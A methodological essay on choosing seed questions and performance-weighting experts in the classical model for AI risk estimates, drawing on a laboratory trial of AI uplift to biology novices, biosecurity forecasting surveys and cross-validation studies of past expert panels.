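Seed questions about food poisoning can test a panelist's understanding of outbreaks, but not of AI. The best source so far for questions about AI is a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of reconstructing a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

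Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may still have helped with parts of the work. On the core task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

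Results are very different for tests on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across several benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. A seed question on uplift must therefore specify whether people will answer questions or do hands-on work.

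The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. While the trial was running, or in the six months after it ended, an analyst could have asked a panel what percentage of each group would complete the core tasks. The question would have been an excellent match for a node about beginners with AI, but a noisy seed. If each of the 77 people in the AI group had a true 5 percent chance of finishing, the number of finishers could easily have been from one to seven, so even a panelist who knew the true chance would have needed a 90 percent range of about 1 to 9 percent. A panelist who answered 5, 15 and 35 percent would have had the result just inside her range. If one fewer person had finished, the result would have been 3.9 percent, outside her range.

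It is even worse to ask how many times higher the success rate would be with AI. Four participants succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18, and if nobody in the internet group had finished, the ratio would be undefined. The trial was also too small to settle the question behind the node. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a panelist who believed in a doubling could be right about AI and still miss the seed. Tasks that around half the participants complete, such as growing cells, make steadier seeds.

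These trials can supply only a limited number of seed questions. In a METR post (2026), one of the people who ran the trial proposes running a new one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Each trial yields only a handful of seed questions, all about the same participants and AI systems.

### How forecasters did on the trial

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives their median forecasts for the core tasks and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

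| Who estimated | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Most respondents guessed too high for both groups, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, guessed highest. Virologists mostly watch people learn under supervision, which may have misled them about beginners with no teacher, but nobody has tested that explanation. The groups of respondents are small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

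Which group looks best also depends on the seed question. The superforecasters' estimates of the success rates were far closer, but their medians imply that AI would double the success rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the observed ratio of 0.79. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians is not exactly the median of the forecasters' ratios. The virologists' main mistake was about beginners, both with and without AI. An analyst whose model has one node for a beginner's chance without AI and another for the effect of AI should therefore use a separate seed for each. A single seed on the success rate with AI would mix the two kinds of knowledge.

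Parry and colleagues then did something close to a classical-model study. They used a scoring rule for quantiles to rank the respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes. They then looked at the best fifth's estimates of the chance that in 2028 people would cause an outbreak, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. This group of 15 had ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all respondents. After the respondents saw the trial's results, the medians fell to 0.10 percent for the top group and 0.2 percent for the whole sample.

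The difference is small compared with the disagreement within the top group, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. Weighting experts by their performance on these questions would have moved the central estimate a little but resolved little of that disagreement. Because Parry and colleagues chose the questions to measure accuracy on the trial, the twelve probably provide less information than twelve independent seed questions would.

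The respondents did think the trial was relevant. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

A repeat with newer AI systems would provide another seed question, but the analyst would have to ask it before panelists saw the first result and one another's forecasts. After respondents had seen both, half of their forecasts for the AI group in a 2026 repeat fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. Forecasts that similar do little to distinguish good panelists from bad ones.

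### When AI would match the virologists

In an earlier survey, specialists made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most participants expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists.

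A question about when AI will reach a given score can be settled only when somebody runs the test. The answer might be wrong even on the day people give it, because an earlier system might have passed if anyone had tested it. An analyst writing this kind of seed question should ask what a named system will score in a test on a fixed date.

Specialists thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The surveys asked different groups, so they don't show that any one person made both mistakes. But the choice of seeds could still greatly affect the weighting, since scoring a panel only on benchmark questions would favor people who expected rapid progress, while scoring it only on the laboratory trial would favor people who expected AI to be of little use. A panelist estimating uplift needs to know both how good AI is at virology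 questions and how little that ability helps a beginner in the laboratory, so the seeds should cover both.

The same survey shows a difficulty with conditional nodes. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI then did so. Yet in the survey that Parry and colleagues began some months later, the median forecast for a similar event was again 0.3 percent. The respondents were not the same, and the later definition also counted economic damage, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular expert failed to follow their own estimates. Still, what people say they would believe if AI passed a test may differ from what they believe once it has. Many AI risk nodes have this conditional form, so modelers should ask the panel again when a condition comes true.

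### Six model seeds

The questions below are invented, like the example seed questions for the other panels. "Trial T" is a future trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and "System X" is an existing AI system.

| Seed question | Node it resembles |
|---|---|
| How many confirmed cases will Agency A report for this year's largest foodborne outbreak? | People harmed by a successful attack |
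| For the outbreaks that Agency B investigates this year, what will be the median number of days from the first patient's symptoms to the first official alert? | Time before anyone notices an attack |
| How many accidental exposures of laboratory staff will Regulator R record this year? | Accidental release |
| Of the students who start College C's next introductory laboratory course, what percentage will pass the practical exam at the first attempt? | A beginner learning basic skills, with teaching |
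| In Trial T, what percentage of the internet-only group will complete all the tasks? | A beginner learning basic skills, without teaching or AI |
| In Trial T, how many percentage points higher or lower will that figure be for the group with System X? | Uplift from AI |

The last two questions match their nodes best, for the reasons that made the 2025 trial useful. The question about College C is a weaker match because its students have teachers and chose to take the course. A panelist could predict the pass rate well and still greatly overestimate how well people do when working alone. The question is still useful because a college can supply an answer every term, whereas a trial takes a year or more to arrange.

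The outbreak question is about the largest outbreak because a typical outbreak is a poor guide to a disaster. Even the largest outbreak is likely to be thousands of times smaller than the epidemics in the forecasting surveys, and it is unclear how well skill at one scale transfers to the other. Answers may span several orders of magnitude, so the analyst should consider using the log scale for the information score.

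Agency B's median detection delay is biased low because the agency can measure delays only for outbreaks it notices. If it notices 60 outbreaks out of 100, its reported median is about the 30th shortest delay, while the median for all 100 is about the 50th shortest. The seed question still has a clear answer, but before panelists estimate the node, they should be told that the agency's figure leaves out the slowest cases.

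Accident counts are often small and depend on who reports. If Regulator R records about 12 exposures in an average year, chance alone could produce anything from 7 to 18. A new reporting rule could double the count even if the number of accidents stayed the same. The seed question should specify the reporting rule, and the analyst should pick a regulator with enough cases that a count of zero is unlikely.

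None of the six seed questions concerns how many people would attempt an attack. Training courses and outbreaks have nothing to do with intent, and a virologist is no better placed than anyone else to judge it. The biosecurity panel could estimate the chance of success and the harm per attempt, while people who study terrorism estimate the number of attempts and answer seed questions from their own field.

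A reasonable mix for a panel with 15 seeds would be five on outbreaks and detection, three on accidents, and seven on beginners and AI. The questions should come from several countries and at least two trials. If they all came from one country, a severe epidemic there could enlarge outbreaks, delay alerts and close colleges at once, affecting half the seeds.

### Hazardous and classified answers

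A seed question that closely resembles a dangerous node may itself be dangerous. For example, a question about how often companies that sell synthetic DNA fail to stop a suspicious order would suit a node about obtaining materials, but an attacker could use the answer to decide whether to try and, if the question named companies, where to try. Even an unanswered question can reveal which step specialists consider hardest. Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute explain that such concerns led them to leave the risk of catastrophe or extinction from engineered and natural pathogens out of the institute's main 2022 forecasting tournament and to ask about it in a separate survey.

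Totals, rates and delays are usually safe to ask about even when methods are not, so the six model seeds are about how many people finished a task, never how they did it. Someone other than the analyst should still read the whole set, because questions that are harmless alone may together point to something harmful. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing the trial, and the board authorized publication. A similar board could review seed questions.

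Keeping questions secret conflicts with the classical model's requirement that outsiders be able to repeat the calculation. The analyst can partly resolve this by converting every question to a scale from 0 to 1, after taking logarithms where necessary, and publishing the converted answers without the wording or units. Anyone could then recompute the weights, because both scores stay the same when all the numbers for a question are shifted and stretched together. The true answer stays in the same bin, and each bin keeps the same share of the range. Outsiders could not judge whether the seeds were relevant to the targets, so an independent reviewer with permission to read the questions would have to vouch for that.

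A government scientist may have seen classified information, such as an unpublished trial or an intelligence estimate, that answers a seed question. Staff at AI companies can have the same advantage, but they can usually declare it. The scientist may not be free to say that she knows the answer, or even that one exists, and asking the analyst to drop the question would itself reveal something about what she knows.

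An analyst could start with perhaps 30 candidate seeds and have a security officer remove any that a panelist may have seen, plus a few chosen at random so that a missing question reveals nothing. It is simpler to use results that nobody has yet. In the 2025 trial, the investigators and analysts did not know which participants had AI until the end, so they could not have leaked the difference between the groups to a government or anyone else. An analyst who collects a panel's answers before that point can be fairly confident that no panelist knows the result.

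Seed questions can have classified answers if every panelist has clearance, but this limits who can take part and who can check the work. Even with open seeds, a panelist with clearance may rightly earn a high weight and then base her target estimates on information she cannot share. This may improve her estimates, but readers without clearance would have to take her reasons on trust. The analyst should report the result with and without the panelists who relied on classified material, so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

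## Whether seed performance predicted accuracy in past panels

Seed questions are worth asking only if the experts who answer them well also tend to answer the target questions accurately. Cooke and Goossens treated this as an open question in 2008. They wrote that it would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting if the differences between experts' scores did not persist beyond the seed questions.

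A direct test is hard because analysts consult experts about targets they cannot observe. Most researchers have therefore tested the method on the seed questions, crudely at first and more carefully later.

### The first 45 panels

The 2008 review compared performance weights with equal weights on 45 panels, using the combined score (calibration times information). Performance weights scored higher on 44 panels, all except one on ammonia. On 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored higher than both the equal-weighted one and the best single expert. On another 15, it was identical to the best single expert.

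Performance weights had a smaller advantage on calibration alone. They scored higher on 30 panels, equal weights scored higher on ten, and five were tied. Much of performance weights' advantage on the combined score came from narrower ranges. On the review's information security panel, equal weights had the better calibration score, 0.80 against 0.71. But performance weights had an information score of 1.72 against 1.01, so the product of their two scores was higher, at about 1.22 against 0.81.

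All these comparisons are in-sample, meaning that the analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. One panel estimated how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces. The true answers to 13 of its 14 seed questions were above the equal-weighted median, so equal weighting had a calibration score of only 0.001. Performance weighting put all the weight on one expert and scored 0.52. That expert may have understood the subject better than the others, or may just tend to guess high and have been asked questions with high answers. Analysts can't tell which from the same 14 answers.

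On a panel about radioactive material moving through soil, all four experts and every combination of them scored about 0.0001 on 31 seed questions. Cooke and Goossens attributed this to the small number of experts and bad luck. A calibrated expert would score that low only about once in 10,000 attempts, so bad luck is a weak explanation.

### Clemen's objection

In a comment on the review, the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether performance weights would still beat equal weights on questions not used to set them. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed, recalculated the weights from the others, used the new combination to predict the removed answer, and repeated this for every seed. Performance weights won on 9 of the 14 panels he tried. If the two schemes were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about 21 percent of the time.

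Lin and Cheng then applied the same test to more of the early panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 panels, but no significant difference with 40. In both analyses, performance weights did worse on removed seeds than in-sample.

Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads, and another says 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, the experts have predicted equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability of tails is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32 percent. The analyst then scores this lower probability against the tail that was removed. Removing a head lowers the combined probability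 of heads by the same amount. When each of the ten tosses is removed and scored in turn, the combination's likelihood is about 1 percent of what it would have been with the original weights.

Removing a question does bias the test, because it shifts weight toward whoever answered that question badly. The example is an extreme case, however, because the two experts are equally good, so weighting them by performance cannot help. The bias remains when more questions are removed at a time. If the analyst removes two tails from the ten tosses, the combined probability of tails drops to about 24 percent. Later tests that hold out several questions therefore share some of this bias and may slightly understate how well performance weights can work.

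In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) also questions Lin and Cheng's calculations, finding large differences between their in-sample scores and the published ones. For one panel on the spread of airborne pollution, Lin and Cheng had combined scores of 0.14 for performance weights and 0.06 for equal weights, while the 2008 review had 0.56 and 0.51. Discrepancies this large are a good reason to set the null result aside until someone repeats the analysis with checked software, though they do not show that the corrected result would favor performance weights.

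In one case, the correction favored equal weights instead. Flandoli and colleagues had tested a 16-seed panel on eruptions at Vesuvius, using eight seeds to set the weights and eight to judge them. They reported that performance weights scored slightly higher than equal weights, 0.377 to 0.365. Cooke found errors in their program, and with the checked program equal weights scored higher, 0.380 to 0.231.

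### Setting weights on some seeds and testing them on others

The Vesuvius test is an example of cross-validation. The analyst divides the seeds into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, which is used only to judge them. With ten seeds and a training set of eight, there are 45 possible splits. For each one, the analyst scores performance weights and equal weights on the two remaining questions, then averages the results across all the splits. The final figure is the average combined score of performance weights divided by that of equal weights, so a figure above 1 means performance weights scored higher on average.

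Colson and Cooke tested this on the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using about 80 percent of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided in favor of performance weights would happen about once in a thousand times. The typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies and found that performance weights scored better in 42, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

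The choice of 80 percent affects the result:

| Share of seeds used for training | Wins for performance weights, of 33 | Probability of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 20 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 26 | 0.0007 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.002 |

Colson and Cooke had a sound reason for choosing the 80 percent row. Weights based on 80 percent of the seeds resemble those a study would actually use, while a training set of 20 percent may contain only two questions, far too few to tell experts apart. The neighboring rows also give nearly the same answer, which makes it less likely that they chose this row because it was favorable.

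The one-in-a-thousand figure is correct only if the 33 studies are independent, which is doubtful. Eight of them evaluated health grants for a single client, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and performance weights won all eight. Without those studies, performance weights won 18 out of 25, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. This still favors performance weights, but it is much weaker evidence.

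Older studies support the same conclusion. Cooke took the 13 early panels with at least 16 seeds, split each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split on 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke combined those studies with their own data, removing overlaps and studies that Eggstaff's team had divided into parts, and found that performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies.

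Results vary widely between panels. On a panel about how human illness depends on the dose of a bioterror agent, performance weights scored twice as well as equal weights on held-out seeds. On a panel about the effectiveness of surgery, they scored less than half as well as equal weights and lost at every size of training set, although they had won in-sample by 0.61 to 0.36. A panel about enrolling children in health insurance in Nebraska was the only one of the 33 on which equal weights won in-sample, but performance weights won on its held-out seeds.

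The best predictor of success was the quality of the best expert. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower. The number of experts and the choice between individual interviews and group sessions made less difference. Panels on which one person held all the weight did better than the rest, with a typical ratio of 2.0 against 1.4. This offers some reassurance to a client who receives one person's opinion, but it does not address the conflict of interest that person's employer may create.

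Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights for a study in which performance weights do better than equal weights in-sample but worse in cross-validation. This is sensible, provided the analyst commits to the rule before seeing the answers to the target questions.

### The method's own yardstick

All these wins are on the combined score, which the classical model also maximizes when it chooses a cut-off. The obvious complaint is that Colson and Cooke judge the method by its own standard. Someone who cares more about avoiding surprises than about narrow ranges might prefer a different standard.

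The complaint has substance, because performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on held-out seeds in the 49 studies, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. Performance weights still score higher on the product of calibration and information because they are much more informative. In the 33 earlier studies, their average information score was about double that of equal weights when the training set included at least half the seeds.

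Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, so they argue that a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 hardly matters, while a doubling of information is large. That reasoning is fair for comparing two experts who have each answered ten questions once, but it is less convincing for averages over many tests, where luck has largely evened out and a modest gap can reflect a real difference in how often the ranges miss the true value.

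A rough calculation shows how big that difference might be. In a study with ten seeds, each test set has two questions, and the calibration score can take only five values, from 0.007 to 0.94. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.56. If every test had been this short and misses had fallen evenly above and below the ranges, averages of 0.54 and 0.43 would correspond to 90 percent ranges that contained the truth about 88 and 74 percent of the time. The real test sets varied in size, so these percentages are approximate. Such short tests also favor ranges that are too wide. A forecaster whose ranges never missed would average about 0.65, more than the perfectly calibrated one, so overly wide ranges could account for part of equal weighting's lead.

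For a risk model, the choice between performance weights and equal weights depends on which error would do more harm. If a decision depends on the 95% quantile of damage, ranges that miss a quarter of the time are a serious fault, and equal weights look safer. If the equal-weighted range is too wide to rule anything out, the extra information from performance weights may justify some additional misses.

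### Errors in central estimates

Researchers can test whether performance weights produce central estimates closer to the truth. This avoids judging the classical model by its own scoring, which does not directly reward that kind of accuracy.

Cooke and colleagues made this comparison for the 49 studies. Their baseline was an equal-weighted average of the experts' medians. For each question, they divided the baseline's squared error by another forecast's squared error, which removes the units. They then took the square root of the geometric mean of these ratios.

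| Forecast | Baseline's error divided by this forecast's error |
|---|---|
| Median of the equal-weighted combined distribution | 1.29 |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 1.43 |
| Median of the performance-weighted combined distribution | 1.58 |

Cooke and colleagues describe these forecasts as 29, 43 and 58 percent closer to the truth than the baseline, which means the forecasts' errors were about 22, 30 and 37 percent smaller than the baseline's.

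The 29 percent improvement comes from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their medians, so an analyst could get it without writing any seed questions. In one of the paper's examples, two experts have lopsided distributions with medians of 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the averaged distribution is 3, because a single high answer pulls it up less. The median of the performance-weighted distribution had errors about 18 percent smaller than the median of the equal-weighted one, which is a better measure of what the seeds added.

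Even that figure is probably too high, because the errors were measured on the same seeds that were used to set the weights. Eggstaff's team made the comparison on held-out seeds and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. That total is less impressive than it sounds, because a few long studies must supply most of it. A study with 22 seeds can be split in about 4.2 million ways, and one with ten seeds in only 1,022. Still, the result favors performance weights on held-out questions, using a measure of accuracy that the method was not built to maximize.

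### Whether the differences between experts are luck

In 2019, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke looked at experts' individual scores instead of combinations and asked whether those scores differ by more than luck can explain. Under what they call the random expert hypothesis, an expert with a high score just had a good day or happened to get questions that suited her.

To test this, they randomly dealt out the panel's answers to each seed question, one to each imaginary expert, so that every imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each study and scored the imaginary experts each time. If the real experts differ only by luck, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical shuffled panel.

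Shuffling can reveal skill because a panel with one reliably good member has a higher average score than its shuffled versions. Suppose that on ten questions one expert misses once and scores 0.68, while another misses nine times and scores almost zero, for an average of 0.34. If shuffling leaves each imaginary expert with five of the ten misses, both score about 0.014.

Cooke and colleagues found that the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with the roughly 25 that chance alone would produce. In 20 studies it was above the 95th percentile, where chance would put two or three. The panel's highest score and the spread of its scores also exceeded what shuffling usually produced. The differences tended to be clearer in studies with more seeds. The researchers estimate that if they declared that experts truly differ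 on all 49 panels, they would be wrong about ten or eleven of them.

This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on a study's seeds. Cooke and colleagues also argue that using equal weights implicitly assumes the random expert hypothesis, so rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting equal weights. That does not follow, because an analyst can believe that experts differ and still doubt that ten questions are enough to identify the better ones. Equal weights then avoid the risk of giving too much weight to the wrong expert. Cross-validation tests whether that risk outweighs the benefit of performance weighting, which the shuffling cannot do.

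If the seeds are related, shuffling can also make one lucky guess look like lasting skill. Suppose an expert happens to anticipate an event that raises every true answer. Shuffling breaks up her run of good answers whether it came from luck or understanding. Cross-validation has the same weakness, as Calleo's work on dependent seeds shows.

### Why the seeds have to come from the expert's field

If some experts do consistently better on seeds, they may have a general habit of giving ranges that are wide enough. That habit should carry over to almost any question, including the targets, so the choice of seeds would hardly matter.

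Colson and Cooke cite an experiment in Cooke, Mendel and Thijs's 1988 paper as showing that an expert's performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict her performance on questions in her own field. They give the population of Venice as an example of a general-knowledge question. They also cite the experiment as showing that experts did no better than nonexperts on such questions.

So at least part of the skill seems to be specific to a subject. This supports the rule that seeds should come from the experts' field, but it also shows that good performance on one set of questions can fail to carry over to another. The mismatch is easy to see with almanac questions, which nobody would mistake for engineering questions. The experiment does not show how far seeds can differ from the target questions before performance on them stops predicting accuracy, and Hemming and colleagues still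 described this as unknown in 2020.

### What held-out seeds cannot show

Cross-validation tests whether experts who do well on some seed questions also do well on others. The same analyst chose both groups of seeds, often from the same source, and both consist of questions that someone could eventually answer, unlike most target questions.

A Dutch study of flood defenses shows that seeds and targets can differ even when they cover the same subject. The seeds compared predicted and measured water levels about 2 meters above the baseline. The targets made the same comparison at levels above 3.5 meters, for which the analysts had no measurements. Splitting the seeds could show whether an expert who understood some 2-meter floods also understood others, but not whether her judgment held above 3.5 meters, where the water might behave differently.

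Seeds can also produce good scores without being relevant, so a good score does not show that the seeds tested the right knowledge. In a study of space debris, the seeds asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986, and the targets concerned the amount of debris over the following ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seeds unsuccessful. Yet the calibration scores were 0.78 for the performance-weighted combination and 0.90 for the equal-weighted one, among the highest in the review. The analysts had also chosen the effective number of seeds to make the combination look as good as possible, a practice they later dropped.

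Cross-validation also does not validate the particular weights that a study uses. Each split produces its own weights, which can differ sharply from the final ones. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, experts' weights ranged from zero to all of the total. Cooke and colleagues accept this point and say that the results support performance weighting as a method but not any specific combination.

### Panels whose targets were later observed

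The direct test is to wait until the true values of the targets are known, then check whether the highly weighted experts were right. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later observed the targets in only 2 of the 45 early panels and in none of the 33 panels from 2006 to 2015.

One of the two is the property panel on which Manager 1 received all the weight. Its targets were the rents of buildings the investment firm managed, and a year later the analysts obtained the actual rents for 15 targets. On the 16 seeds alone, the calibration score was 0.33 for performance weights and 0.056 for equal weights. When the analysts counted the 15 rents as additional seeds, the score rose to 0.82 for performance weights and fell to 0.005 for equal weights.

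This is encouraging for performance weights. The equal-weighted medians had been too high for 12 of the 16 seeds, and if the same pattern of errors had continued on the targets, the equal-weighted score would have fallen to about 0.002, close to the actual result. The performance-weighted score improved even though a longer test is harder to pass. But the second pair of scores is not an independent test, because the 15 rents were by then among the data used to set the weights. Cooke and Goossens also note that the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the true values. The seeds were also unusually good, since a city's office rents are about as close to the rent of an office building as a seed could be.

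In the other study, nine experts estimated each morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange at the close of the previous day. The same questions served as seeds and targets, so the study could not test whether skill on one kind of question carries over to another. Both combinations had a calibration score of 0.95, but the experts predicted the opening price no better than a simple historical average did. Apparently, the closing price already reflected anything they knew. A panel can therefore be very well calibrated without predicting better than a simple rule, so it helps to compare the two.

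Two panels on rents and share prices are very little evidence for a method that analysts have used more than a hundred times. Other studies could add to that evidence with modest extra effort. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) asked eight experts how steel moved through the American economy in 2012, weighted them on seed questions with Cooke's method, and then updated the combined estimates with official statistics. They wanted to estimate the flows more accurately, but the same design would let an analyst check whether the experts with the most weight had been closest to the official figures.

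Forecasts are the most promising source of evidence, because their outcomes become known without any extra effort. The 49 studies include four panels on future antimicrobial resistance, in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, each with four to six experts and eight to ten seeds. Health agencies measure resistance routinely, so the forecasts can be checked against later figures. But the Spanish panel would be a poor test of the weights, since its best expert had the lowest calibration score of any best expert in the 49 studies. Four panels are also too few to settle the question, because performance weights would do better in all four by luck alone one time in 16.

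## Whether seed performance predicts accuracy on AI risk nodes

Nobody appears to have compared AI specialists' seed scores with their later accuracy on the nodes of a risk model. The case for weighting these specialists by seed score therefore rests on two claims. The first is that experts who do well on some seed questions also do well on others like them, and the second is that the seed questions draw on the same skill as the nodes. Cross-validation of past panels supports the first claim but provides almost no evidence for the second.

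Even if seed scores reliably measure skill at seed questions, they will predict accuracy on an AI risk node poorly when that skill is only weakly related to accuracy on the node. Suppose seed scores have a correlation of 0.8 with experts' underlying skill at seed questions, and that skill has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy on the node. If seed scores are related to accuracy on the node only through that skill, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and seed scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in the experts' accuracy. Even a perfect measure of the skill would raise the correlation only to 0.3.

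### Sorting nodes by how far they are from a known answer

Seed performance is probably much more relevant to some nodes of a model than to others. The table sorts nodes by how close anyone can come to checking them.

| Kind of node | Example | When the answer arrives | What a good seed score could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability result due soon | Share of unpublished tasks that a named AI system solves | Within months | Performance weights |
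| Effect in a controlled trial | Beginners' success rate in a laboratory with AI | One or two years | Performance weights for the trial, with less confidence outside it |
| Yearly incident rate | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | The following year | Performance weights for the total, but not for AI's part in it |
| Attacker's choice or unseen catastrophe | Whether a group with a future AI system would attempt a biological attack | Perhaps never | Very little, though a bad score may be a warning |

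Questions about capability results closely resemble seed questions, so there is little doubt that seed performance is relevant to them. Questions about trial results are nearly as similar, but risk models usually require an estimate of the effect outside the trial, where attackers choose their own tools and schedule.

Incident rates are published every year, so forecasts of them look easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about one such measure, losses from cybercrime. The FBI had reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. For 2031, the two forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. Seed questions about past or upcoming FBI figures could show which experts understand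 the total. But a risk model depends on the difference in losses between slow and rapid progress, which nobody will ever observe because only one of the two futures can happen.

The same survey included events with no precedent. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, the median was 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Waiting does little to test forecasts like these. A decade without a catastrophe would barely favor an expert who puts the yearly chance at 0.1 percent over one who puts it at 1 percent, because the first gives such a decade a probability of 99 percent and the second gives it 90 percent.

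### A tournament with short-run and long-run questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of relevance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and some about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had known answers. Those 38 can stand in for seeds, and the questions about risk by 2100 can stand in for the most distant nodes.

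The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The questions could therefore separate practiced forecasters from the public, but the results gave no good reason to prefer either practiced group.

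The two groups had similar average accuracy, but experts did better on AI and superforecasters did better on climate technology. Across the three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what AI systems went on to achieve, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Whatever the reason, a score pooled over both subjects would have been a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust.

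Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Someone can score well on such questions by expecting nothing unusual, so a high score is doubtful evidence of skill at estimating how a new technology might break a trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and an analyst can calculate a median without seed questions.

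The institute then compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. In a post written with Avital Morris before the answers came in, the institute had already noted one likely reason. On many short-run questions, people who were very worried about a risk and people who were not had given the same forecasts. If two equally credible camps both give an event a 30 percent chance, they remain equally credible whether or not it happens. If the worried camp instead says 60 percent and the other says 20, and the event happens, the worried camp becomes three times as credible as the other. Analysts choosing seeds for a disputed node could therefore look for questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

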